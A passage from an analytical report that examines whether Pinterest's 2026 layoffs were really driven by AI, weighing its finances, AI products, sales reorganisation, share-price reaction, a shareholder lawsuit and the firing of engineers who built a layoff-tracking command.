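| Share repurchases, first quarter | $1.98 billion, once | 8.5 to 9.4 years of savings | About 20 years of savings |
| Purchase of tvScientific | $465 million, once | 2.0 to 2.2 years of savings | 4.7 years of savings |
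| Minimum spending with AWS | $800 million a year on average | Savings cover 26% to 29% | Savings cover 12.5% |
| Increase in research and development, at the first-quarter rate | $196 million a year | Savings cover all of it | Savings cover about half |
| Extra AI chips, as forecast in February | About $48 million a year, at 1% of likely 2026 revenue | Savings cover it more than four times over | Savings cover it about twice over |

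The table excludes the Elliott notes because they brought in cash. Repaying the $1.0 billion in 2031 would take more than four years of savings, even at the higher estimate.

On either estimate, the saving is far too small to explain the repurchases and easily large enough to pay for the extra chips that Donnelly forecast. Pinterest's stated reason for the cut is therefore financially plausible, but that doesn't establish that it is true, because a company's money goes into a common pool. Suppose that in June Pinterest saves $8 million on salaries, spends $8 million more on AI chips and buys $8 million of its own shares. Its accounts would be identical whether the job cuts paid for the chips, as a manager might say, or for the shares, as a critic might.

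Choosing between them requires knowing what Pinterest would have done without the job cuts. It might have bought the same chips and repurchased fewer shares, or accepted a lower margin, but published accounts record only what a company did. Pinterest also reports its whole business as a single segment, so an outsider can't trace money from, say, a closed sales team to a new machine-learning group.

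The amount is also small for a business of Pinterest's size. Even if the whole $50 million a year meant for sales and AI talent had gone to AI engineers, it would have raised research and development spending by only about 3% from its annualized rate in the first half of 2026. Changes in share-based pay changed that spending by more than $50 million in the second quarter alone.

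## How Pinterest used AI, and which jobs were cut

If AI replaced the people Pinterest laid off, the work its software was doing by January 2026 should match the jobs it cut. Pinterest has told investors a lot about its AI but very little about which jobs those were.

### AI in the product

Most of Pinterest's AI chooses pictures. When someone opens the app, software selects images from a huge collection and ranks them by how likely that person seems to save or click on them. It learns from what people search for, what they click and which pictures they group on the same board. On Pinterest's May call, Ready said the model that ranks search results now considers up to 16,000 of a user's actions over two years. The improvements are small in percentage terms but affect a very large audience. On the February call, for example, he told investors that a model called OmniSage had increased saves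 across the site by 4.5%.

The new models replaced older software, so Pinterest did not need to dismiss anyone to make way for them. No staff could arrange a personal feed by hand for each of 600 million people. The models may have saved some engineering work, since one model, PinRec, now serves every part of the site in place of separate models for each, and fewer models might need fewer people to maintain them. But Ready presented PinRec as a way to give users better search results and advertisers cheaper clicks, and did not mention staffing.

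Pinterest also uses AI to describe pictures that come with too little text. It chose the model Qwen for this, according to *Why Pinterest is going all in on open-source AI* (Lazzaro, 2026). A museum or picture library might employ someone to write such descriptions, but Lazzaro doesn't report that Pinterest had employees doing this work before.

Pinterest Assistant is a chat feature for shoppers. A user can ask by voice, text or picture for a rug to suit a particular living room. A language model interprets the question and plans the steps, then uses Pinterest's own search and recommendation systems to find products. Pinterest's business was advertising, and it had no shop assistants whose work the feature could replace. The Assistant was still in public testing when Pinterest announced the job cuts, and most US users did not get it until the end of July.

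Performance+, the automated advertising service, removes human work mainly at advertisers and their agencies rather than at Pinterest. In a standard campaign, an advertiser chooses an audience, decides what to bid, sets a budget and prepares the images. Performance+ automates much of this and needs half as many inputs. On Pinterest's August call, Ready described these steps as tasks that advertisers "historically had to manage manually". By the first quarter of 2026, about 30% of Pinterest's revenue from ads meant to prompt a purchase or similar action came through Performance+.

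Automation could still save some work for Pinterest's own sales staff, who help customers plan and adjust their campaigns. If a small retailer's campaign is largely automated, one account manager can look after more retailers. Ready said Pinterest would offer direct support where it could produce growth and "scaled support" elsewhere, which probably means shared teams or automated help. Pinterest was also testing Business Assistant, a chatbot that advises advertisers on trends and where to spend next.

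Of Pinterest's AI products, Business Assistant overlaps most closely with the jobs the company is known to have cut. But it was still in beta in August, and Pinterest had been hiring sales staff in the meantime. Managers may have cut some sales jobs in anticipation of such tools, although Pinterest did not give that as a reason.

### AI in engineers' work

Coding was the clearest case of AI taking over tasks that Pinterest's employees used to do. In February, Ready estimated that AI generated about half of the company's new code. In August, a TD Cowen analyst asked how Pinterest checked that its AI spending led to real productivity gains. Donnelly answered that weekly pull requests per engineer had risen 45% in the year to July. A pull request is a set of code changes that an engineer proposes for colleagues to review. She added that incident numbers and service reliability had stayed about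 the same, which is some evidence that the extra changes were not causing more faults.

If every pull request represented the same amount of work as a year earlier, Pinterest could have produced the previous year's output with 31% fewer engineers. This figure is the best evidence that AI could have replaced workers at Pinterest. However, a pull request can be anything from a corrected spelling to a major new feature. Donnelly did not say whether the typical request had become larger or smaller, how many Pinterest accepted, or how much time engineers spent reviewing them. AI tools make it easy to produce many small changes, each of which still needs checking.

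The layoffs could also have raised the average. Suppose eight engineers on a team of ten each submit five pull requests a week, and the other two, who mostly supervise, submit none. The average is four. If the company dismisses the two supervisors, the average rises 25%, to five, although nobody is writing more code. Pinterest said it was reducing layers of management, so this may account for some of the 45%, but an outsider can't tell how much without knowing which engineers left.

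A figure for July also cannot show what the tools could do in January, when managers were choosing which jobs to cut. Ready's estimate for AI-generated code dates from closer to the cuts, but it is a poor measure of labour saved. Even if AI writes half the code, engineers still have to decide what to build, check the result and fix it when it fails. Pinterest was also still adding research and development staff in the last quarter of 2025, so it seems to have used faster coding then to build more rather than to employ fewer engineers. Headcount outside tvScientific fell in the first half of 2026, but Pinterest did not say how many of those who left were engineers.

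There is less evidence that AI was saving labour elsewhere in the company. Donnelly said Pinterest would extend its model-routing system, which sends each request to a suitable AI model, to more internal tools, including some for sales staff, in the second half of 2026. In May, Ready said Pinterest was beginning to count the use of internal AI tools when it measured sales performance. Companies usually do this when they want staff to use a tool more, so AI had probably not taken over much of the sales team's work by January.

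### The saving from open models

In August, Ready said open models cost Pinterest less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed ones. The developer of an open model publishes it for others to run and modify, while companies generally pay to use a closed model through its owner's service. Pinterest trains open models further on its own data and runs them on rented computers.

The claim has been fairly consistent. In February, Pinterest put the cost reduction at about 90%, and in March it told Lazzaro that open models cost less than 10% as much as leading closed ones. It repeated the 8% figure on its third-quarter call, according to AlphaSense's *Pinterest Inc Earnings* (2026). A large saving is plausible because a small model trained for one job can be much cheaper to run than a large general-purpose one.

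But Pinterest did not name the closed models in the comparison or define a transaction. It also didn't say whether the cost included the extra training, the engineers who do it, or chips that sit idle at quiet times. On quality, Ready claimed that Pinterest's latest models beat closed ones by 34 percentage points on the relevance of shopping recommendations, but he did not describe the test on the August call.

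The figure doesn't cover all of Pinterest's AI, either. Vicky Gkiza, a vice president of product management, told Lazzaro that the company still used OpenAI for some features and for internal work such as coding. The saving on open models therefore doesn't show how much the engineers' coding tools cost.

The comparison is between two kinds of software and excludes salaries, so none of this shows that AI replaced employees. It is more relevant to the claim that Pinterest cut jobs to pay for AI. According to Lazzaro, Pinterest settled on open models in late 2025, shortly before it disclosed the restructuring plan. If each AI task was about to become much cheaper, the company had less need to cut jobs to fund AI.

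Pinterest could reply that it intended to use AI far more. With models at 8% of the price of closed ones, its usage would have to grow 12.5 times before the bill matched what closed models would have cost at the original level of use. Expanding a chat feature from a small test to most US users could produce that growth. Pinterest's spending on chips rose in 2026 despite the cheaper models. The cost claim therefore weakens the case that Pinterest needed the savings from the layoffs, but it doesn't show that the company used them for something else.

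### Which jobs went

Pinterest has not published a breakdown of the cuts by function, country or seniority, and it treated the names of those dismissed as private. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had confirmed firing two employees over what it called a "clear violation" of its policy and their former colleagues' privacy.

The official list of layoff notices from California's employment department (EDD) confirms the 118 job cuts in the state, 98 of them at Pinterest's headquarters, 651 Brannan Street in San Francisco. The list omits job titles, which employers normally include in the notices they send to the state. The 98 could be engineers, recruiters, sales staff or a mixture, since a headquarters usually houses all of these.

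The state classed all three Pinterest entries as layoffs rather than closures, so the offices that Pinterest intended to give up were probably elsewhere. CoStar News lists offices in Toronto, Seattle and Chicago, among other places, but Pinterest did not tell the publication which would shrink or close. The company had doubled its Manhattan space only the year before, on a long lease, so it had recently been planning for growth.

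The site layofftracker.us lists no Pinterest notices outside California, but some of the remaining cuts may still have been in the United States. Employers generally have to give notice only when a layoff at one site passes a certain size, so Pinterest could have dismissed 20 people in each of several cities without appearing on any state's list.

The best information about which jobs were cut still comes from Donnelly, who in February mentioned sales staff, measurement staff and, by implication, managers. She gave no numbers for these groups and did not mention engineers, even though AI had made the most progress in coding. Some engineers may well have lost their jobs, but there is no public evidence that Pinterest cut engineering more heavily than other departments, as it might have done if AI coding tools were the reason for the layoffs.

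There is little sign that software was doing the work of the measurement staff Pinterest laid off. Pinterest planned to connect its advertising system to the software that advertisers use to judge results, so that data would pass between them automatically, which could eventually remove some routine reporting. But in February, Ready was still describing most of these connections as plans for later in the year, and Pinterest was already refilling the measurement jobs.

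Posts by dismissed employees could show that a team had lost people, but not what share of the team had gone, because only some people who leave announce it publicly. Job advertisements are also limited evidence, because they show whom a company wants to hire, not whom it actually hires, and Pinterest was already adding staff for AI work before the cuts. It would be useful to compare AI vacancies after January with those from the previous autumn, and then check how many Pinterest filled.

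Pinterest's statements about AI hiring don't include a number. A spokesperson repeated to Lazzaro in March that the strategy included "hiring AI-proficient talent", and added that "some roles are transformed" as technology changes. In August, Donnelly promised only to invest in specialised talent where the return was clear. "AI-proficient" is also vague, since it could describe a researcher who builds models or a salesperson who uses a chatbot to prepare for meetings. Pinterest had begun to judge its salespeople partly on their use of such tools.

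By referring to transformed roles, the spokesperson came closer to saying that AI had replaced workers than Pinterest did in its January filing. But a transformed role still exists, perhaps with different duties, and Pinterest did not say which roles it meant.

### The sales reorganisation

The sales overhaul explains the known cuts better than AI does. According to Pinterest's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) of 20 January, Lee Brown became chief business officer that day, in charge of global sales, content, customer-facing operations and the marketing of advertising products. The position was new. Brown had been chief revenue officer at the delivery company DoorDash and, before that, had run advertising at Spotify for six years.

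He started two days before the board probably approved the restructuring plan. That is too little time to plan hundreds of dismissals, so others must have done most of the work before he arrived. But companies usually take weeks or months to recruit a senior executive, so Pinterest was probably preparing to change its sales organisation while it was planning the layoffs, and the two were presumably connected.

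Pinterest also had a strong commercial reason for the change. Revenue growth in the United States and Canada was still only 9% in the last quarter of 2025, as the large retailers it relied on limited their spending. Medium-sized and small advertisers were spending more freely, but serving them takes a different sales organisation because there are many more of them and each spends less. Jeremy Goldman of the research firm eMarketer told Reuters that Pinterest also had to win over advertisers who already had sophisticated tools on larger platforms.

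Besides reducing the payroll, Brown changed how the sales organisation worked. On the May call, Ready said Brown had replaced or moved leaders in parts of the international and sales organisations. He was also placing salespeople closer to their clients and changing their incentives to make them more accountable. Technical sales specialists would soon have targets for how many customers they persuaded to use particular products. In August, Pinterest was still restructuring its teams for small and medium-sized advertisers, and had appointed a new head of international sales.

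People lose their jobs in changes like these even when a company doesn't need fewer staff. A salesperson whose main skill is keeping a few large retailers happy may be poorly suited to advising hundreds of smaller firms on measurement. Pinterest was still expanding its sales force in the last quarter of 2025. After the cut, Donnelly named investment in sales headcount among the main reasons for higher operating expenses in both the first and second quarters of 2026.

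AI may still have contributed indirectly to the layoffs. Pinterest used to sell mainly brand advertising, which aims to make people aware of a product. Ready said its sales staff now also had to sell ads that advertisers judge by clicks and purchases. AI does much of the targeting and bidding for these ads. As customers adopt automated campaigns, Pinterest needs fewer people to adjust settings and more who can explain the results, so AI could eliminate a salesperson's job without doing all of the work. But Pinterest had begun moving away from brand advertising several years earlier, and it would have had reason to pursue smaller advertisers in 2026 even without new AI.

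In August, Donnelly reminded investors that she had expected growth outside the United States and Canada to slow in the second quarter, partly because of "deliberate leadership and structural changes" in sales. She expected the reorganisation to continue causing some disruption in the third quarter. European revenue growth fell from 27% in the first quarter to 12% in the second and about zero in the third.

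Much of that slowdown came from retailers based in Asia, not from Pinterest's sales teams. These retailers had moved advertising to Europe in 2025 after changes to US tariffs, which made the comparison with the previous year harder, and some then pulled back. PPC Land linked the timing to the European Union's decision to end its customs exemption for parcels worth up to €150 on 1 July 2026. On the third-quarter call, management estimated that the retreat of such sellers had taken about 11 percentage points off European growth, according to AlphaSense. Without that loss, growth adjusted for exchange rates would have been about 12% instead of 1%, compared with 16% in the first quarter. The disruption in sales can account for only part of the remaining difference, since the comparison with 2025 had also become harder. But Donnelly had warned of the disruption before the second-quarter results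 were in, so it was not simply an excuse for a bad quarter.

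## How investors reacted

Pinterest's shares fell $2.49, or 9.6%, to close at $23.41 on 27 January, the day news of the restructuring plan reached the market. Job cuts reduce costs, which normally helps a share price, so something about the plan must have worried investors enough to outweigh the expected savings. Several analysts thought investors were worried about weak advertising. If they were right, AI was probably not the whole reason for the cuts, although a share price is only indirect evidence of what managers were thinking.

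### Reading a one-day fall

PPC Land reported a loss of $2.49, which implies a previous close of $25.90, but it gave the starting price as $23.57. The shares had closed at $25.75 after the November fall, so a close of $25.90 would mean they had recovered only 15 cents in twelve weeks.

A one-day change in a company's share price partly reflects movements in the wider market. The usual way to remove that part is to subtract the change in a broad index such as the S&P 500, then look at companies with similar customers. Meta and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, are natural comparisons because they also earn most of their revenue from advertising. If both had dropped 3% that day, for example, only about 6.6 percentage points of Pinterest's fall would be left to explain. An industry-wide slump could account for most of the fall only if other advertising companies had lost 5% or more, which would have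 been major news. The updated Reuters report, *Pinterest cuts up to 15% jobs to prioritize AI push, shares sink* (Singh, 2026), mentions no such slump and attributes the fall to Pinterest's announcement.

The timing also suggests that the announcement caused the fall. *Pinterest Stock Gaps Lower After AI-Driven Layoffs* (Horner, 2026) reports that the shares were already down 7.5%, at $23.97, by 10:33 a.m. More than three-quarters of the day's loss had thus come in roughly the first hour of trading. The drop took the shares to their lowest level since April.

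Other news could still have contributed. The day before, Meta had finished opening its Threads app to advertisers worldwide, which gave Pinterest's customers another place to spend. An article on Finviz also reported that traders on Kalshi, a prediction market, put the chance of OpenAI buying Pinterest at 54%. Hopes of a bid may have been supporting the price, and some shareholders may have decided that a company undergoing restructuring was a less likely target. A round-up of the day's AI news in *AI Daily* (de Sa-Mota, 2026) included an OpenAI tool for scientists and a European investigation of X, but no new rival in shopping or visual search.

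With nearly 700 million shares outstanding, Pinterest lost about $1.7 billion in market value that day. Two weeks later, Donnelly put the annual saving from the plan at $100 million. If investors had expected only a saving of that size, the company's value should have risen. But the daily change is a net figure, and the price alone can't show what produced it. Investors might have added 4% for lower costs and taken off nearly 14% for worse sales, or added nothing and taken off 9.6% because they disliked the AI plan.

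### How analysts explained it

Some analysts thought Pinterest was preparing for disappointing sales. RBC Capital Markets described the restructuring as "foreshadowing a revenue shortfall", and Wells Fargo called it a "cautious early read" on 2026 revenue. HSBC was harsher, writing "it's not working" about the near-term outlook and the long-term strategy. The *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026), filed in a shareholder lawsuit, is the source of these quotations, and the shareholders' lawyers had good reason to choose the most negative remarks.

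Other analysts were more positive about the shares, at least before the announcement. Benzinga's *Pinterest stock slides as layoffs spark fresh growth fears* listed an average price target of $38.60, far above the market price. UBS and Goldman Sachs had both lowered their targets earlier in January but still recommended buying, while Morgan Stanley had raised its target.

Jeremy Goldman of eMarketer told Reuters that without clear savings or a convincing way for AI to bring in revenue, the cuts "look more defensive than strategic". His firm made a similar argument in *Pinterest trims workforce to keep pace in AI-driven ad market*, which noted that job cuts tied to AI investment often lift technology shares, and that Pinterest had just introduced a campaign-planning tool much like one Meta had long offered. By this reasoning, investors may have accepted that Pinterest was moving money to AI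 but doubted that it would catch up.

Goldman's objection was fair in January, when Pinterest had said how much the plan would cost but not how much it would save. Donnelly gave the savings figure on 12 February, and the shares fell again. She also gave a weak revenue forecast that day, so the fall doesn't show that investors were indifferent to the savings.

A third explanation is that investors feared AI chatbots would take over the searches that bring shoppers to Pinterest. Barton Crockett of Rosenblatt had lowered his rating for that reason in November, according to Newsio, though he acknowledged that chatbots were "not meaningfully in Pinterest's space" yet. This fear could help explain why the shares were cheap in January, but it is a less convincing cause of the sudden fall on the 27th, unless investors took the restructuring as confirmation that Pinterest was worried too.

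RBC's explanation fits the later results best of the three. Pinterest's fourth-quarter revenue and first-quarter forecast both fell short of analysts' expectations, as RBC had suggested they would. HSBC wrote after those results that the restructuring announcement "had already set a low bar for earnings expectations", so at least one other bank had treated the cut as a warning about the business.

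### What the fall means for the AI-washing charge

If Pinterest emphasised AI to please shareholders, the attempt failed that day. The AI explanation may still have limited the fall in the share price, but nobody can observe how far the shares would have fallen if Pinterest had blamed the same cuts on weak advertising.

The fall in Pinterest's share price also doesn't show why the company gave AI as a reason for the layoffs. Managers wrote the filing before they knew how the market would respond, so they may have tried to impress investors and failed. They had some reason to expect a better response if, as eMarketer noted, similar announcements had often lifted technology shares. But a company that sincerely wanted to move money to AI could have written the same filing and seen its shares fall just as much.

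The analysts who saw the cut as a sign of weak sales had no access to the board's discussions, but their reading is still useful because Pinterest's directors would have known more than the analysts did. The board probably approved the plan about three weeks after the fourth quarter ended on 31 December. By then, directors should have known roughly how much revenue Pinterest had made and had an early idea of how the new year was going.

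On the February call, Ready said Pinterest was "not satisfied with our Q4 revenue performance". He blamed tariffs for much of it, but added that the quarter had shown where the company needed to move faster, above all in attracting a wider range of advertisers and changing its sales organisation. The restructuring plan was meant to speed up the sales changes, so Ready came close to saying that disappointing revenue contributed to it. Growth was slower than Pinterest's directors wanted, but revenue of $1.32 billion was still within the range the company had forecast in November.

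### Results and share prices after January

The share price continued to move sharply on news about revenue growth. The table compares the January fall with the moves after three sets of results.

| Announcement | Revenue | Analysts' expectation | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring plan, 27 January | None reported | None | Down 9.6% to $23.41 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025, 12 February | $1.32 billion | $1.33 billion | Down 16.8% to $15.42 the next day |
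| Second quarter, 4 August | $1.18 billion | $1.15 billion | Down as much as 9% after hours |
| Third quarter, 29 October | $1.174 billion | $1.21 billion | Down 14.2% to $17.19 after hours |

In February, Pinterest's forecast was more disappointing than its results. The company expected first-quarter revenue of $951 million to $971 million, below the $980.6 million analysts had predicted. Donnelly said the largest retailers had cut their advertising by more than Pinterest expected and that the problem might get slightly worse. HSBC lowered its price target by 30%, to $17.40.

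The shares had also fallen 21% between the two announcements, from their price after the restructuring news to $18.54 on 12 February, the close implied by the $3.12 loss the next day. This earlier decline was about twice as large in dollars as the one on 27 January. It could have come from second thoughts about the restructuring, worry about the coming results or a general fall in technology shares. The January announcement accounts directly for only about a quarter of the $10.48 that the shares lost between 26 January and 13 February.

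Pinterest's first-quarter revenue exceeded its February forecast. The company generated $312 million of cash after equipment purchases, which StockStory's *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) Beats Q2 CY2026 Sales Expectations But Stock Drops* (2026) put at 30.9% of revenue. That implies revenue of about $1.01 billion, roughly $40 million above the top of the forecast. Some of the difference may have come from tvScientific.

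Pinterest's second-quarter revenue and profit, reported in August, beat analysts' expectations, with adjusted earnings of 43 cents a share against a forecast of 36 cents. AP (2026) reported that Pinterest forecast third-quarter revenue of $1.19 billion to $1.21 billion. This was close to analysts' estimates, but it meant growth of about 13% to 15%, down from 18%. The shares fell by as much as 9% in after-hours trading, according to Insider Monkey's *Pinterest (PINS) Warns on Growth While Etsy (ETSY) Cuts Staff*. After-hours prices can move sharply on few trades, but the fall suggests that investors sold because of slower growth, despite the good quarter.

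Some later share price moves are harder to connect to new information. The shares fell more than 8% during the day when Ready spoke at a Goldman Sachs technology conference, although he largely repeated what he had said in August about trouble in the international business. Pinterest also announced on 28 August that Donnelly, who had given investors most of the figures on the restructuring, would leave at the end of October, as Insider Monkey's *Pinterest’s (PINS) CFO Exit Tests Whether The Growth Story Holds* reported.

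In October, Pinterest reported third-quarter revenue of $1.174 billion, $16 million below the bottom of its own forecast range. It forecast $1.425 billion to $1.475 billion for the holiday quarter, below the $1.52 billion analysts had expected. StockStory's *Pinterest (NYSE:PINS) misses Q3 2026 sales expectations, stock drops 14.2%* (2026) put the shares at $17.19 immediately after the results. That was above their February low but 27% below their closing price on the day of the restructuring news.

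The longer-term decline in the share price is a poor measure of whether the restructuring worked. Since January, Pinterest had also bought a company, borrowed from Elliott and repurchased many of its own shares, all of which affect the value of each share.

### Separating the cuts from tariffs and European rules

Pinterest's revenue growth slowed from 18% in the second quarter to 12% in the third. According to AlphaSense, management attributed about three percentage points of the slowdown to Asian sellers cutting their advertising after the European Union changed its customs rules. It attributed another two points to the timing of Amazon's Prime Day sale and of spending linked to the football World Cup, and one to exchange rates. These factors account for all six points, so management attributed none of the slowdown to the job cuts or the sales reorganisation.

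These are management's own estimates, and executives would rather blame customs rules than their restructuring. The calculation also explains only why the third quarter was worse than the second, not how either quarter would have gone if Pinterest had kept its staff. For example, if the loss of experienced sales staff reduced growth by two points in both quarters, growth would have been 20% and then 14% without the cuts, and the slowdown between them would still have been six points.

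European figures support the explanation about sellers. Revenue in the region was flat at $193 million even though users rose 7%. Average revenue per user fell 7%, to $1.21, according to Engage's *Pinterest cresce del 12% nel Q3 2026* (2026). A sudden retreat by Asian retailers would produce that pattern, but so would the disruption in sales that Donnelly had warned of.

The United States and Canada offer a better test of the damage. Pinterest had begun its sales changes there, in its largest market, and was now extending them abroad. If dismissing salespeople had badly hurt the business, the region should have been one of the first places to suffer. Revenue there grew 14% in the third quarter and 15% over the first nine months of 2026, compared with 9% in late 2025.

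The improvement doesn't prove that the restructuring helped. tvScientific added revenue that Pinterest hadn't had a year earlier. The comparison with 2025 also became easier, because Asian retailers had already reduced their US advertising that spring, when the United States changed its exemption for small parcels. Tariffs therefore depressed US revenue in 2025 and made growth in 2026 look stronger.

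Any effect of the January cut on revenue was probably small compared with these other influences, and its effect on profit is also hard to identify. In the third quarter, operating expenses, excluding share-based pay and some other items, rose 9%, more slowly than revenue. But cost of revenue, which includes most of Pinterest's computing, rose 21%, and the adjusted profit margin slipped slightly to 29% despite any savings from the job cuts.

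### The shareholder lawsuit

On 30 March, shareholder Ivan Uziel sued Pinterest, Ready and Donnelly in federal court in Northern California, according to PPC Land's *Pinterest sued over tariffs* (2026). The class action covers people who bought Pinterest shares or other securities between 7 February 2025 and 12 February 2026. The complaint accuses the company and the two executives of breaking US securities law by misleading investors about the advertising business.

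Uziel alleges that Pinterest hid that it was losing revenue from advertisers or was likely to, that it had overstated its ability to cope with tariffs, and that the damage was serious enough to make a restructuring probable. The complaint contrasts this with executives' public optimism. In May 2025, for example, Ready said Pinterest's strategy had made it "more resilient than ever". On the same day, Donnelly told analysts that tariffs had affected "small pockets of spend".

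According to the complaint, the truth came out with the November results, the January restructuring announcement and the February results. The stock fell $2.49 a share after the January announcement, about a fifth of the $12.77 it lost across the three falls.

To recover money for the January fall in Pinterest's share price, the plaintiffs have to show that it happened because investors learned what the company had allegedly concealed. That gives them a reason to favour RBC's reading of the layoffs as a sign of weak revenue. If investors sold because they doubted Pinterest's AI plan or feared chatbots, the plaintiffs' claim for the January fall is much weaker.

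The lawsuit quotes Pinterest's AI reasons for the cut but doesn't allege that they were false, and the statements it challenges all date from before the restructuring announcement, so it is not an AI-washing case. But it attributes the layoffs to falling advertising demand, which is quite different from Pinterest's explanation.

Uziel's complaint offers little direct evidence of what executives knew. His lawyers list only public sources, such as company filings, earnings calls and analysts' reports. They point out that Ready and Donnelly sold shares worth more than $13.5 million during the period, of which Donnelly sold $9.1 million. The sales might suggest that the two expected the price to fall, though executives paid largely in shares often sell some. The lawyers also note that both spoke regularly about advertisers' reactions to tariffs, which shows they were aware of the risk but doesn't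 show that they had foreseen a restructuring.

On 15 June, the court appointed the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow as lead counsel, representing three union pension funds as co-lead plaintiffs. The firm's *In re Pinterest, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), updated on 6 July, estimated investors' total losses at $4.4 billion and listed the case as ongoing. The allegations remained unproven, and the estimate comes from lawyers who are seeking damages.

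The case could eventually produce better evidence about the layoffs than the share price does. If it survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand internal documents, including any that show when Pinterest began planning the restructuring and what managers then expected from advertising. US law normally bars such demands while the motion is pending.

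## How employees reacted

Unlike investors, Pinterest's employees knew which colleagues had lost their jobs and how managers had explained the layoffs. But the company gave them only partial information, and it fired two engineers over an attempt to find out more.

### The list of dismissed staff

Ready warned staff of the layoffs by email, a few days before he discussed them at a company-wide meeting. Between the two, the chief technology officer, Matt Madrigal, held a separate meeting. Employees asked which teams had lost people and whether more cuts were coming, according to a summary on Finviz of CNBC's reporting. *Pinterest cracks down on dissent, fires engineers for an internal layoff tool* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the chief security officer, Andy Steingruebl, told engineers Pinterest would not distribute a list of those laid off because it wanted to protect their privacy.

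Teddy Martin, an engineer who had kept his job, then used the company's Slack to share a command that showed how large the cuts were. He told The Verge in April that he had seen someone mention the command (Feiner, 2026, *Pinterest said he violated laid-off colleagues' privacy. Now he's going public*). An administrator deleted the post a couple of hours later. At 11:29 the next morning, Martin received an invitation to an urgent meeting at 11:30, and Pinterest fired him for what he says it called "gross misuse of privileged access". He learned that his health insurance would end the next day, the last of the month, which puts the firing on Friday 30 January and the post on the 29th.

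The command, ldapsearch, is a standard tool for querying a directory of user accounts. Companies deactivate an account when its owner leaves, and Martin's version counted the recent deactivations at each office, without names. The totals would also have included people who had just resigned, so they would only have approximated the number laid off.

In CBS News' *Pinterest fired 2 engineers who built an internal layoff tracker*, a Pinterest spokesperson said that two engineers "wrote custom scripts improperly accessing confidential company information" to identify the names and locations of everyone dismissed, and then shared the results. She said they did this after the company had clearly told them it would not share such information.

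Several employees disputed this within days. They said the engineers had only posted instructions for querying the existing staff directory, which anyone in the company could open (Small, 2026, *Pinterest Employees Built a Tool to Track Layoffs. The CEO Fired Them*). A current employee later told Feiner that Pinterest had internal guides to the directory and that its AI assistants would "happily" explain how to use it. The employee had seen several versions of the command and said the one Martin shared did not produce names.

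In April, Pinterest changed its account of what Martin had done. Ivy Choi, a spokesperson, told The Verge that anyone could make his command list names by leaving out its last line, and that another engineer had demonstrated this after his post. She said Martin then "egged on others" to save data about their former colleagues before it expired. Martin's spokesperson, Douglas Farrar, replied that Pinterest had fired Martin for identifying people and now acknowledged that his command didn't identify anyone. He called the privacy accusation "without merit and defamatory".

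Farrar has a point about the first statement, which said both engineers wrote scripts that revealed names. Choi's version could still justify some discipline if Martin did urge colleagues to save the names. The Slack messages would probably settle that, but Feiner quotes only the two sides' descriptions of them.

Some dismissed employees objected to a tool that could reveal they had lost their jobs. One told The Verge of being "in shock" that it was circulating, because it might take away their choice of whom to tell. In a poll on Blind, an anonymous forum for technology workers, nearly 200 people said that if they lost their jobs, they would want colleagues to be able to find out or wouldn't mind. The respondents chose to take part, and few of them may have been among those Pinterest dismissed. Even if most people wouldn't mind, they can't waive privacy on behalf of a colleague who wants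 it.

Human Resources Director's *Pinterest fires employees that tracked AI layoffs* argued that it is normal for employees to ask who has gone, but that many employers would treat collecting and circulating names from confidential systems as a serious breach. Martin's counts fall somewhere between the two, because they named nobody but a count of one could identify someone in a very small office.

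Pinterest's refusal to release a full list of names is weak evidence that it was hiding a pattern of cuts that didn't match the AI explanation. Employers commonly withhold such lists, and Pinterest says it had given its privacy reason before anyone posted a script. A full list would have helped to test the explanation, since colleagues could have looked up each person's team, but Martin's command sorted people only by office.

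### Ready's remarks on dissent

Ready held his company-wide meeting the same Friday, soon after Pinterest fired Martin. CNBC obtained a recording. "Healthy debate and dissent are expected, that's how we make our decisions," he said, as quoted by CBS News. But he saw "a clear line between constructive debate and behavior that's obstructionist". He told employees who were "working against the direction of the company" to consider finding a job elsewhere.

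According to Information Age, an Australian technology publication, Ready also said in the speech that Pinterest could not tolerate obstruction when "the odds are stacked against us", and described it as a small company competing with some of the largest in history. This matches what he had told investors in November about the bigger platforms' lead in AI advertising, although it doesn't explain why Pinterest chose to cut particular jobs.

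The CEO also defended how much the company had disclosed. Fintool's *Pinterest CEO Fires Engineers Who Built Tool to Track Layoffs* (2026), a machine-written summary that draws on CNBC's recording, quotes him saying people had a "natural curiosity" about the layoffs. He said Pinterest had told staff about some of the major structural changes and would explain the smaller ones within each team. Employees therefore knew more than the public about where the cuts fell, even without a list.

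Ready's speech made the firings harder to defend as a matter of privacy alone. Pinterest's official statements were about access to data, but Ready talked about people who opposed the company's direction. Martin, who says he was known for asking hard questions at meetings, believes Pinterest wanted to get rid of someone willing to challenge its decisions. Choi told The Verge that the company fully supports employees discussing layoffs with colleagues and leaders. Pinterest could have had both motives, and a labour tribunal would have to decide which mattered.

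### Whether the law protected the engineers

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together over pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. It is illegal for an employer to fire someone for using this right. LeadDev's *Pinterest fires two engineers for building layoff-tracking tool* (2026) reports that both engineers worked in the United States. The Act therefore probably covered them, unless they were supervisors, whom it excludes.

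Employers may also protect confidential data, which in this case conflicts with employees' right to discuss layoffs. Ben Sachs, a professor of labour law at Harvard, told Feiner that the Act protects employees who discuss layoffs using information the company has made available to them. He thinks they don't lose that protection merely because the discussion might reveal who was laid off. He added that the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the Act, would look at how the engineers got the information, whether it was confidential and what they did with it.

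Joshua Nadreau, a lawyer at Fisher Phillips, which represents employers but not Pinterest, thought the case was less clear-cut because Martin could open the directory but used it for something the company hadn't intended. Martin's motive would matter too. Trying to show colleagues how Pinterest was conducting the layoffs could count as mutual aid, Nadreau said, but checking whether a friend had lost his job would not. Martin says he wanted to help his coworkers "stress less, focus more", and he posted the command where they could all use it, which looks more like mutual aid.

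When an employer gives a lawful reason for a firing, the Board usually asks whether it would have fired the person for that reason anyway. In Feiner's article, the current employee said that a colleague who still worked at Pinterest had posted a very similar command on Slack earlier in the year. Pinterest's privacy explanation for firing Martin looks weaker if the company knew about that post and did nothing. The comparison means much less if nobody in management noticed the post or if it came before Steingruebl's warning.

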